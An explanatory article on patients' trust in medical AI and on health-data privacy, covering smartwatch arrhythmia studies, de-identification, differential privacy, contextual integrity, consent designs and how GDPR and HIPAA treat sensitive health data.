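# Privacy, sensitive health data and trust in AI decisions

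## What it means to trust an AI decision about health

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a person's data to draw conclusions about their health or advise on their care. Hospitals use it to read X-rays and retinal photographs and to flag patients who may have sepsis. Outside the hospital, it runs in watches, phone apps and chatbots. All of these systems need personal data, some of which people would otherwise tell only a doctor. Anyone who depends on such a system therefore has to judge both how its operator treats the data and whether to believe the result. The two judgments are easy to confuse, partly because the word "trust" covers both.

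### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers do not agree on what trust in medical AI is. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies and found that only 15 defined the word, no two of them in the same way. A workable definition is a person's willingness to depend on a system, or on those who run it, when they have something to lose. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust requires risk, meaning that the person must see that a bad outcome is possible and care whether it happens.

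Trustworthiness means the qualities that make a system or institution deserve trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so either can exist without the other. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. A person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

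A watch that warns of an irregular heartbeat shows how the three can differ. An optical sensor reads the pulse, and software looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 people who reported no earlier diagnosis. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, a 2025 review, reports that 2,161 of them (0.52%) received a warning over a median of 117 days. The researchers then mailed out patches that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the standard test of heart rhythm. Of the 450 people who returned a usable patch, 34% had fibrillation on the recording. Because fibrillation comes and goes, and participants wore the patch some time after the warning, a recording without fibrillation doesn't prove the warning was wrong. When the watch gave a warning while the wearer had the patch on, the ECG confirmed fibrillation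 84% of the time. This figure measures one part of the watch's trustworthiness, which doesn't depend on how the wearer feels.

Stanford Medicine's *Apple Heart Study demonstrates ability of wearable technology* (2019) reports that 57% of notified participants sought medical attention. According to the study's published abstract, that figure is based on 1,376 people who returned a survey. Seeing a doctor shows reliance on the notification, but it is poor evidence of trust, because a wearer may doubt the watch and still book an appointment to be safe, or trust it completely and put the visit off.

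A watch that gives no alert is harder to judge. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it catches, is unknown for different populations, according to the 2025 perspective *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*. A wearer who takes the lack of an alert as a sign of good health is relying on an ability that nobody has properly measured. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "unwarranted" when it has no basis in what the system can actually do. Such trust is still tempting. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring* (2025), patients who recorded their own ECGs with a smartwatch said that a normal automatic reading made them feel safe and an abnormal one made them anxious.

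Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust in a watch at all. On an influential view, we can trust only what can betray us, as a friend may have done when they fail us, while a failed alarm clock merely disappoints. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, set out two answers for medical AI. Hatherley concludes that doctors can rely on an algorithm but cannot trust it, because it has no commitments to break. Ferrario and colleagues define trust as a way of relying on a system in which the user stops checking the things that make it reliable. Hanhart and Zohar place trust in the developer, the regulator and the hospital, all of whom can answer for their conduct, and speak only of reliance on a single output about a single patient. *Between map and maze* (2026) objects that this division is too clean for practice, where the model, the institution and the people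 involved all affect what counts as trustworthy.

Researchers ask patients in surveys whether they trust "an AI", and patients answer, so the wider use of "trust" is hard to avoid when reading the research. But however the word is used, Hanhart and Zohar are right that good reasons to trust the organization behind a system do not show that its output is right for a particular patient.

### Four things a patient may trust

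Trusting someone usually means trusting them to do something in particular. Jacovi and colleagues build their account on this idea and use "contract" to mean a specific behaviour that a user expects a system to uphold. They take their examples from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, in which privacy and data governance form one requirement and accuracy is part of another. An operator can meet either requirement and fail the other. A patient's trust has at least four objects worth separating.

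| Object of trust | In the case of the watch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The organization | The manufacturer, and any hospital or insurer that works with it | It puts sales ahead of the wearer's health |
| Its handling of data | Limits on who sees, keeps and reuses the pulse record | A breach, or a transfer the wearer never agreed to |
| The accuracy of the output | A warning that matches a real disturbance of rhythm | A false alarm, or a missed episode |
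| The clinician who acts on it | The doctor who orders an ECG or dismisses the warning | Uncritical acceptance, or a wrong treatment |

Patients make similar distinctions. *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care* (Jackson, 2026) comments on a synthesis of 25 interview-based and other qualitative studies. The synthesis classes privacy and the opacity of AI decisions as individual concerns, separate from damage to the relationship with the physician and the accountability of health organizations. One definition that Mertz and colleagues collected, from research on video consultations, treats patient trust as the sum of trust in the care organization, the staff, the treatment and the technology, which the patient may trust to different degrees.

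Trust in AI can be separated from trust in the physicians and institutions that use it, but the two are not necessarily independent. In the same review, a German trial on prostate cancer found that participants trusted AI more when a physician controlled it, and interviews in Sweden suggested that women's trust in AI for mammography followed from their trust in the health care system. Patients who say they trust an AI system may therefore be expressing mostly their trust in the hospital.

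### The path of the data

Handling a patient's data involves several stages, starting with collection. In the Apple Heart Study, participants consented in a phone app, and their watches then recorded their pulse in the background. Other systems collect data through a scan, a blood test or a conversation that a doctor types up.

During training, developers build a model from many people's records. Hanhart and Zohar explain that diagnostic systems typically learn from images labelled by experts and do not change once a regulator has cleared them. A model is therefore built mostly from other people's records, and a patient's own data need not improve the model used to assess them. The same person's record may be used in training before they become the subject of a decision, but agreeing to the decision does not mean agreeing to the use of their record in training.

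Using health data to make a particular decision often produces more data. In the Apple Heart Study, a warning from the watch led to a video consultation and then to an ECG patch worn for up to a week. There are about half a billion such watches in the world, so offering the same follow-up to everyone who gets a warning would create a very large new store of heart recordings.

Stored data remain at risk after the decision. Jackson cites 772 health care data breaches in 2025, the most in any year so far. Reuse, or secondary use, means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for, such as training a new model on old care records. Patients tend to have the least control over reuse. Jackson notes that a patient may be able to refuse an AI note-taker in the consulting room, but a hospital cannot always switch off its analytics for one person.

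### Sharing, using and believing

People's responses to a health AI system differ in at least three ways: whether they share data with it, whether they use it and whether they believe its results. Studies often combine the three, sometimes in the definition of trust itself. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition that equates trust with willingness to accept AI, believe its suggestions and decisions, share tasks with it and contribute information. A person who wears a health watch every day and shares the data without a thought, but ignores every warning, has no clear level of trust under this definition.

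How researchers measure these outcomes affects what they find. The measure that is easiest to use is a rating scale, such as one running from "very little" to "very much". It records the respondent's attitude towards whatever they had in mind. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, mostly of clinicians. Only 57 measured trust, and of those, 41 used self-report, 17 looked at behaviour, and 6 checked whether trust matched the system's competence. The measures varied so much that the reviewers could not establish how far, or in which direction, stated trust differs from actual reliance.

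In a vignette experiment, researchers describe a situation and vary its details at random. For example, half the participants might read that a smartwatch's maker deletes pulse data after 30 days, and the other half that it keeps the data indefinitely. Everyone then rates how much they would believe the same warning of an irregular pulse. Because the versions are assigned at random, the researchers can attribute a clear difference in the average ratings to the wording. The method is limited by its lack of realism, since participants have no irregular pulse to worry about and don't give up any data.

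Choice experiments put several features in competition. Participants choose repeatedly between two watches that differ in accuracy, price and data handling, and the analyst works out how much each feature weighs. A common model gives each option a value V, the sum of its weighted features, and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to V and deletion of the data adds 0.5. Deletion is worth as much as ten points of accuracy, and about 62% of the time people would pick a watch that deletes the data over an otherwise identical one that doesn't. This is a good way to learn what people would give up for privacy, but we learn little from it about what they believe, since someone may prefer the more private watch and think its warnings are no more accurate.

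What people do with advice shows more directly whether they believe it. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide alone, see the AI's advice and then decide again. In a 2025 experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the doctors switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was correct. When they were correct at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases. A single trust score cannot show that the doctors were right to resist the wrong advice but mistaken to resist the correct advice.

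### How many patients trust AI with a diagnosis

The broadest baseline for patients' trust comes from *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between 1 February and 1 November 2023, and asked them to rate how much they trusted an AI to provide accurate information about their diagnosis. Of the 13,496 who answered, 5,887 (43.6%) chose "much" or "very much". Most of the rest did not express distrust, since 37.7% chose "medium" and fewer than one in five chose "little" or "very little".

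In other answers, however, 71.4% of the same patients said they would rather go to a facility that uses AI. If AI and doctors were about equally accurate, 72.9% would want them to work together, with the doctor making the final decision. More than half (53.2%) worried about the protection of their personal data.

Part of the gap between 71.4% and 43.6% comes from the questionnaire, so the gap does not prove that people will use AI they do not trust. The item on facilities offered no neutral answer, while the item on diagnosis did. Among respondents who did not choose "medium" on the diagnosis item, 70% trusted the AI. The two questions still concern different things, but the percentages alone do not show how far apart those things are.

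The figures also don't represent the public, or patients in general. Staff handed out the questionnaires and displayed them in waiting rooms, and patients who were willing and able filled them in. About half of the responses came from radiology departments, whose patients tend to be more stable and mobile than others. Nearly three quarters of respondents said they knew little or nothing about AI, and the fieldwork is now three years old. Busch and colleagues also concede that some answers may reflect feelings about health care as a whole, which is the mixing of objects described above. Trust also varied with health. Among patients in very good health, 50.4% would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26.0% of those in very poor health, though only 196 people in that group answered.

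The published breakdowns compare patients by gender, age, education, health, use of devices and knowledge of AI, but not by whether they worry about their data. So the survey shows that worry about data and doubt about diagnoses are both common, but not whether the two are related.

### How data handling could affect belief

There are two routes by which it might, and they work quite differently.

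Data handling can be evidence about the operator. Patients cannot inspect a model's accuracy. In an account that Afroogh and colleagues describe, people infer trustworthiness from cues they can see, such as a company's logo, the look of the interface or a displayed accuracy figure. A clear promise to delete data could be another cue, because an organization that is careful and honest with records may also be careful and honest about its algorithm. This inference is reasonable up to a point. It gives the patient some information about the people in charge but very little about whether the software recognizes fibrillation, since a firm can write an excellent privacy policy for a bad product. It is a separate question whether managing data risk well can make the system itself deserve trust.

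*Before and beyond trust* (2021) cites care.data, the plan to pool patient records from general practices in England, as a case in which asking for trust backfired. People who doubt that they have reasons to trust an organization will stop depending on it if they can.

Withdrawal acts through the other route, by reducing the data that the system receives. A wearer who worries about the maker may take the watch off at night or turn monitoring off, and since fibrillation is intermittent, the watch may miss an episode during any gap. Limits set by the operator can have a similar effect if they remove information that the model needs. Other people may be harmed too. Hanhart and Zohar stress that a model's errors tend to fall on groups underrepresented in its training data, so if people who refuse to contribute records differ medically from those who agree, the finished model may serve the refusers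 worst. The mechanism is clear enough, but all this rests more on how such models work than on experiments with patients.

The routes can have opposite effects. A strict limit on data could make patients more inclined to believe a result while making the result less accurate, and few patients could notice. An experiment that changes only the description of data handling, and holds the stated accuracy fixed, can test the effect of that description but not how the same limit would affect a working system.

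## What a higher or lower level of privacy means in an AI system

A privacy level is a set of limits on health data, and an operator can tighten one limit while loosening another. For example, a smartwatch maker might delete every pulse record after a month but let its advertising staff read the records until then. Six limits come up repeatedly in medical AI: who sees the data, how easily someone could link the data to a person, how long the operator keeps it, what the operator uses it for, where the processing happens, and whether people must opt in or opt out.

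### Why privacy has no single scale

Take two invented services that look for atrial fibrillation.

| Dimension | Watch service | Hospital service |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | Analysts see a daily summary; nobody sees the raw pulse | Cardiology staff see the full recording |
| Identifiability | A random code | Name and patient number |
| Retention | Indefinite | 30 days |
| Purpose | Health warnings, product development and advertising | The patient's own care |
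| Place of processing | On the watch | On a hospital server |
| Choice | On unless the wearer opts out | Off unless the patient opts in |

One system is more private than another if it is at least as strict on every dimension and stricter on at least one. Neither of these systems meets that standard, since each is stricter than the other on three dimensions. Intuition doesn't settle the matter either, because a patient whose cousin works in the cardiology department may prefer the watch, while someone who dreads advertisements for heart medicine will prefer the hospital. An analyst could weight each dimension and add up the scores, but the weights would only express one person's fears. The dimensions also interact. For example, keeping data for ten years matters much less if nobody can connect the data to anyone. An experiment that compares "high" with "low" privacy therefore has to define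 both terms, or participants will fill in the details themselves.

Operators more often advertise a privacy technique than a full set of limits. Each common technique tightens the limits on one or two dimensions of privacy and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Removing identifiers and controlling access

De-identification starts with deleting or disguising direct identifiers, such as names and addresses. A careful operator then alters anything else that could single a person out, such as a rare characteristic. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), gives a detailed example in its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* (2025). I-MED, the country's largest diagnostic imaging network, gave patient data to Annalise.ai, then its joint venture with an AI company, to train a diagnostic model. Between April 2020 and January 2022, it shared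 fewer than 30 million imaging sessions and a similar volume of written reports. I-MED had first replaced names, addresses and patient numbers with scrambled codes, shifted dates at random, grouped unusual values into large categories and blacked out text on and around the images. The regulator judged the remaining risk of re-identification low enough that the records were no longer legally personal information. Annalise.ai did find and report a very small number of cases in which identifying details remained.

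De-identification can fail because of the information that stays in the record. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, point out that richer data are more useful but also make people easier to identify. A postal code, date of birth and sex can be enough to pick out one person. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a set of anonymized medical records by matching them with the public voter roll. Records can also reveal something about a patient even when nobody can tell which record is theirs. If a clinic's records for one day list only a few diagnoses, a neighbour who saw a patient go in can narrow the patient's condition down to those few.

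UK Biobank, a research database with genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers, gives researchers records with identifiers removed. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, The Guardian found in March 2026 that researchers had put such records online dozens of times. One file held dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's consent, a reporter found that person's diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive replied that there was no evidence of any participant "being unwillingly identified". Both accounts can be true, because this volunteer had agreed to the test. But the lack of known victims is weak reassurance, since anyone who secretly identified a participant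 would have little reason to report it.

Access control means deciding who may open or query a dataset, through passwords, approvals or a secure computing environment. It no longer protects the data once an approved user takes a copy. In April 2026, sellers listed UK Biobank data on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba* (2026) reports that accredited organizations had downloaded the data and that there had been no cyberattack. The British government said that nobody had bought the data. In a UK Biobank report (2026), the chair of the database's oversight committee called the offer a serious breach of the agreement with the research institutions involved. Such an agreement gives the operator grounds to act against a user, but it cannot undo the copying. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese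 website* reports that UK Biobank plans to introduce an automated check around the end of 2026 to stop participant data from leaving its research platform.

Users who see only totals can still learn about individuals. Dwork and Roth give the example of a Mr. X whose record is in a medical database. An analyst asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both questions cover a large group, but the analyst can subtract the second answer from the first to learn whether Mr. X has the trait.

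### Keeping data on the device, and computing without seeing them

With on-device processing, the watch or phone analyses the data and the raw recording never leaves it, so the manufacturer cannot leak the recording. Whoever holds the device may still be able to access it, and whatever the device does send can be revealing. For example, a message that the wearer may have atrial fibrillation is health information even without any pulse data. Developers also had to train the software on people's recordings.

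Federated learning applies a similar idea to training. A central server sends the current version of a model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the changes, sends out the improved model and repeats the process. No hospital hands over a record, but because the changes depend on the records, someone who sees them can sometimes reconstruct part of the data. The finished model may also be open to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training set. Developers therefore often add other protections. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google combined encryption-like techniques with random noise when it trained a text-selection feature, so that the model would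 memorize less.

Encrypted computation lets people calculate with data they cannot read. One method is secret sharing. Suppose 1,000 patients answer a yes-or-no question, and two clerks, Alice and Bob, need to count the yeses. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Each patient's phone picks a random number from 0 to 1,000 and sends it to Alice. The phone then subtracts that number from the answer, adds 1,001 if the result is negative, and sends the result to Bob. A patient who answers yes and draws 640 sends 640 to Alice and 362 to Bob. Either number alone looks random. Alice and Bob then add up everything they have received and divide the total by 1,001. The remainder is the exact number of yeses.

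The patients' privacy depends on Alice and Bob not comparing their lists. Other methods let a server run a model on an encrypted scan and return an encrypted result that only the hospital can decrypt. None of these methods hides anything from the people who receive the final answer. The count is exact, so anyone who can get a second count with one patient left out can repeat the attack on Mr. X.

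### Differential privacy, term by term

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the result of a computation. Whoever runs the computation adds a measured amount of randomness, so that the result would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. A procedure M meets the standard if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and for every S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

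- D is a dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one person's record added or removed.
- M is the randomized procedure, such as publishing a count with some noise or training a model. M(D) is its result.
- S is any set of possible results, for instance all counts above 600.
- P is the probability that the result falls in S. The data are fixed, so the chance comes entirely from the randomness in M.
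- e^ε is the largest ratio allowed between the two probabilities. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

D and D′ are interchangeable, so the limit holds in both directions. At ε = 0, the result carries no information about the data and is useless. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely. Karmitsa and colleagues note that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics but often accept ε = 10 in deep learning, where the permitted ratio is about 22,000. This ratio is an upper limit on the leak, and the actual leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee alone doesn't ensure that.

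Suppose a clinic wants to know how many of its patients have a diagnosis of depression. An app asks each patient and sends the clinic the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Flipping two coins gives the same probabilities: the patient answers truthfully if the first coin lands heads, and otherwise says yes or no depending on the second. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea, known as randomized response, in 1965.

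The app scrambles each answer separately, so here D and D′ are the two possible true answers for one patient. A patient with the diagnosis sends "yes" with probability 3/4, and a patient without it sends "yes" with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. For "no", the two probabilities are swapped, so the larger is again 3 times the smaller. Setting e^ε = 3 gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The clinic can still estimate how common depression is. If p is the true share of patients with the diagnosis, the expected share of yeses is

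(3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2.

If 35% of the answers are yes, the estimate of p is 20%. This estimate is less precise than an ordinary survey's. With 1,000 patients, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the survey had recorded everyone's true answer.

An observer who sees one patient's "yes" learns something too. Among 1,000 patients, 200 have depression, and 150 of them send "yes". Of the 800 without it, 200 also send "yes". So 150 of the 350 yeses, about 43%, come from patients with depression. A "yes" therefore raises the chance that a patient has the diagnosis from 20% to about 43%, while a "no" lowers it to about 8%. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) explains that, by *Bayes' rule*, a bound on the probability of each answer also bounds what an observer can infer from it. After a "yes",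 the odds of depression, which were 1 to 4, are 3 to 4, and they could not have risen by more than a factor of e^ε. The patient could still plausibly deny the diagnosis. Whether 43% is low enough depends on who is looking and what they might do with the information.

Repetition weakens the protection because the budgets add up. If the app asks the same question twice and scrambles the answers independently, the total is 2 ln 3, and two yeses raise the probability from 20% to 69%. It therefore matters whether a stated ε covers one report or all of them. If a watch sends a daily report with ε = 0.1, the wearer's total could reach 3 after 30 days, which allows a ratio of about 20, although the manufacturer could still truthfully advertise 0.1.

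The value of ε also does not determine who sees the real data. In the "central" form of differential privacy, patients send their real answers to an organization that adds noise only when it publishes. If 600 people have a condition, it might report 598 or 603, but a thief who breaks into its database finds the real answers. In the "local" form, as in the depression example, each device adds noise before sending anything, so the database holds no real answers. This requires much more noise overall. In a "distributed" form, participants share the work of adding noise. For example, Alice and Bob might add a little noise to their total before announcing it. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2023), in *I Need a Better Description*, stress that the risks differ substantially between the central and local forms, so a patient who reads only that an app uses differential privacy cannot tell whether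 the company holds their record.

The value of ε is also hard to interpret. When Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, asked 311 lay people what risks they would accept, they converted ε into statements that misuse could occur in one out of a given number of cases. Companies may also overstate the guarantee. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published guidelines for evaluating such claims, which give the example of a vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible, a promise the definition does not support. Many machine learning systems use a weaker version of the definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the formula. Karmitsa and colleagues show that δ must be tiny, because with n people in the dataset and δ slightly above 1/n, a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen person's whole record would meet this weaker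 definition.

Differential privacy also does not protect people from what a study finds. Dwork and Roth discuss a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a medical database shows that smoking causes cancer. They do not count this as a leak, since the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record. That definition is reasonable, but the smoker still has to pay the higher premium. Another limit is that a diagnosis has to depend heavily on the patient's own scan, while differential privacy would require it to depend hardly at all on that scan. The technique can protect the people whose records trained a model, but it cannot hide a patient's scan from whoever runs the model to assess it.

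### Control, secrecy and appropriate flow

Techniques change who can learn what. Whether a change reduces privacy depends on how privacy is defined, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* concludes that no definition is generally accepted. Three accounts of privacy lead to different conclusions about a hospital that sends de-identified scans to an AI company. I-MED's transfer is close to a real example of this case, since its patients were not notified and did not consent.

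On the control account, people have privacy when they decide what happens to information about them. Germany's constitutional court took this view in 1983, when it recognized a right to "informational self-determination". I-MED's patients did not decide what happened to their scans, so on this account they lost privacy however well the company de-identified their records. A defender of the transfer could reply that a scan nobody can connect to a patient is no longer information about that patient, so the patient has nothing left to control. Australian law takes a similar approach. But this reply depends on how well the scans are de-identified, and some patients may care what their scans help to build even if nobody can ever identify them.

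The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses medical information as an example of information that is private even though many people in the health system know it. This is a problem for the view that privacy is secrecy, which implies that people lose privacy whenever others learn something new about them. On that view, a patient would lose some privacy each time a radiologist looked at a scan. The view also implies that the transfer was harmless except where identifying details slipped through, but would become harmful if someone later re-identified the records.

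The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from the observation that people expect health information to be shared, within limits. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* notes that many patients would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) argues that privacy is intact when information flows in line with the legitimate norms of its setting. A full description of a flow needs five parameters. The last is the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information passes.

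| Parameter | A scan in ordinary care | I-MED's transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The imaging clinic | The imaging clinic |
| Recipient | The referring doctor | An AI developer |
| Type of information | A named scan and report | De-identified scans and reports |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for the patient's care | Without notice or consent, under a contract against re-identification and onward disclosure |

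The recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle have all changed, so the theory starts with a presumption against the transfer. Nissenbaum allows this presumption to be overridden, because otherwise it would rule out every useful new practice. An analyst weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Better reading of scans serves the purposes of health care, but Nissenbaum also argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to doctors or stay away. How far this applies to I-MED depends on how its patients would react if they knew about the transfer, which the regulator's inquiries into de-identification did not address.

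Contextual integrity handles the I-MED case best because it lets both critics and defenders say exactly which change they are arguing about. It also explains why a second radiologist may read a scan without asking the patient, which the control account struggles to do. But its verdict is less definite than those of its rivals, and its starting presumption in favour of established norms is open to challenge. Nissenbaum favours these norms because they reflect a settled compromise, but concedes that critics may see in them only the preferences of the powerful. There may also be no settled norm for AI training to start from.

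Another difficulty is that none of the five parameters covers what the recipient does with the data. The same company could use the same scans to detect tumours or to help an insurer set premiums. Nissenbaum now leans towards adding a parameter for use, partly because one company can acquire another's data by buying that company. In two large vignette studies she carried out with Kirsten Martin, people responded to all five parameters and could read an incomplete description in different ways. This matters for survey design, because a question about sharing "health data with AI" leaves out most of the parameters.

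### Opt-in, opt-out and granular consent

Under opt-in, an operator may use a person's data only after the person agrees, whereas under opt-out it may use the data until the person objects. The two rules therefore differ in how they treat people who do nothing. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of patients would agree to the use of their scans for training, 10% would refuse and 70% would not respond. The operator could use the scans of 20% of patients under opt-in and 90% under opt-out.

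Nissenbaum treats consent as one transmission principle among many. If consent were all that mattered for privacy, any practice would be acceptable once a patient had clicked "agree", and a patient with a contagious disease could veto reports to public health officials. Consent also does little to restrain what happens to data later. UK Biobank's participants are volunteers, and their records still ended up on a shopping site.

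A single yes or no is too coarse when the same recording may go to a cardiologist, a university and a software company. Granular consent lets people choose separately by type of data, recipient or purpose, and dynamic consent lets them change their choices later, but these choices take more effort. Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* with seven cardiovascular patients aged 55 to 74, all of whom had tracked their own health for more than a year. Each patient tried two smartphone prototypes. One showed the recipients and purposes on a single screen. The other used several screens and let the patient choose which data to share with which recipient.

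The researchers found no significant difference in usability, workload, perceived control or willingness to share. Willingness averaged 5.0 out of 7 for both designs. Perceived control was, if anything, higher for the single screen, at 5.6 against 4.9. With seven participants, only a very large difference would have shown up reliably, so the result does not show that the designs work equally well. The patients were also comfortable with technology and willing to share from the start.

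The interviews are more informative. Most of the patients preferred the multi-step version, even though it took more time and attention. They wanted fine control over recipients they distrusted, such as insurers and policymakers, and were content with shortcuts for doctors and researchers. Several wanted to be told at the start of the consent process about any use of AI. Experts who helped plan the prototypes had asked for visible, adjustable limits on how long data are kept, but the patients were largely indifferent to storage time and cared much more about who would receive the data.

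## What makes health data sensitive, and how sensitivity changes people's caution

The heart patients in the consent study worried more about who would receive their data than about how long it would be stored. Their concern reflects one of several competing views of what makes health data sensitive. The choice between them matters in practice because lawmakers, companies and researchers must decide which data need extra care.

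### Five accounts of sensitivity

On the simplest account, some types of data are sensitive and others are not, whoever receives them. *Tapping into Key Drivers* (Kelly, White and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that treated weight and blood type as less sensitive than genetic disorders and sexual orientation. On the harm account, data are more sensitive the more their exposure could hurt someone, for instance if an employer or insurer used the data against them. The stigma account focuses on one kind of harm, the loss of other people's respect. On the permanence account, a genome is sensitive because nobody can replace it the way they would replace a stolen password. Finally, sensitivity may depend on who receives the data, so that a diagnosis is sensitive only when certain people or organisations have it.

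Four cases pull these accounts apart. The recipient account has no column below, because it gives no answer until someone names a recipient.

| Case | Type of data | Harm if exposed | Stigma | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol value | Medical, so sensitive | Usually small | Little | Changes with diet and medication |
| Psychiatric note | Medical, so sensitive | Possibly a job, or custody of a child | Often severe | The illness may pass, but the history remains |
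| Shopping list that reveals a pregnancy | Retail, so not sensitive | Depends on who finds out | Depends on the woman's circumstances | The pregnancy lasts for months |
| Genome | Medical, so sensitive | Partly unknown in advance | Usually little | Lifelong |

The type account handles the first three cases poorly. It treats the cholesterol value as being as sensitive as the psychiatric note, and it doesn't count the shopping list as sensitive at all. Permanence doesn't explain the shopping list well either. A pregnancy is temporary, but for a woman hiding one from a violent partner, it may be her most dangerous secret. How long a fact stays true affects how long the harm can last, but has little bearing on how severe the harm will be.

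A genome also reveals information about relatives. Suppose a woman publishes hers, and it contains an inherited variant that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. Anyone who knows her family can now work out that her sister has about a 50% chance of carrying the same variant, even though the sister never agreed to share this information. Genomes therefore don't fit the usual assumption in accounts of sensitivity that each record concerns one person, who can weigh the risk and decide. The woman can't fully weigh the risk of publishing even for herself, because researchers are still learning what many variants mean.

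The harm account explains all four cases best, as long as it considers who receives the data. Stigma is then one of the harms, permanence makes them last longer, and the recipient determines which of them are likely. A cholesterol value is harmless when a cardiologist sees it but may cost the patient money when a life insurer does. Likely harm is a good guide to how much protection a record needs, but it doesn't reliably show who was entitled to read it. If a hospital clerk reads a neighbour's psychiatric note out of curiosity, tells nobody and soon forgets it, the neighbour has suffered no harm but still has a complaint. Contextual integrity explains the complaint better, because the clerk broke the terms on which the neighbour confided in the hospital.

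### Where the law draws the line

Nobody can estimate the likely harm of every record in advance, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a cruder starting point, the type of data. It places health data in a "special category", alongside genetic data and facts such as religion and sexual orientation. Health data are personal data that reveal something about someone's physical or mental health, including data about the care they receive. Organizations may not process them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or treatment by a professional with a duty of secrecy.

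The cholesterol value and the psychiatric note therefore have the same formal status. The exceptions depend on who receives the data and for what purpose, so a cardiologist can use the value for treatment without the explicit consent that an advertiser would normally need. The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted the category broadly. In October 2024 it ruled that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer might be buying it for someone else. The ruling didn't concern groceries, but by the same reasoning a retailer that uses a shopping list to label a customer as pregnant would probably be handling health data. A broad interpretation is hard to limit, because many ordinary purchases reveal something about a person's health.

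Under US federal law, whether health data is protected depends first on who holds it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* reports, citing the health department, that the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) generally applies to care providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and their vendors. So HIPAA protects a cholesterol value on a hospital's computer but usually not in a fitness app. Within the hospital, it mostly treats types of data alike. One exception is the notes a therapist keeps separate from the rest of the record, which others generally can't use without the patient's specific authorization. This extra protection doesn't extend to a psychiatric diagnosis in the ordinary chart.

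In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned that medical records lose their HIPAA protection when patients copy them into a chatbot. This applies only to the chatbot company's copy, since the hospital's copy remains protected. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* offers a HIPAA contract for business services such as ChatGPT Enterprise, so a hospital can put a patient's record into an OpenAI product under HIPAA, while a patient who puts the same record into the consumer version does so without it. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *Microsoft Copilot Health*, notes that consumer tools are also not subject to HIPAA's rules on security and breach notification.

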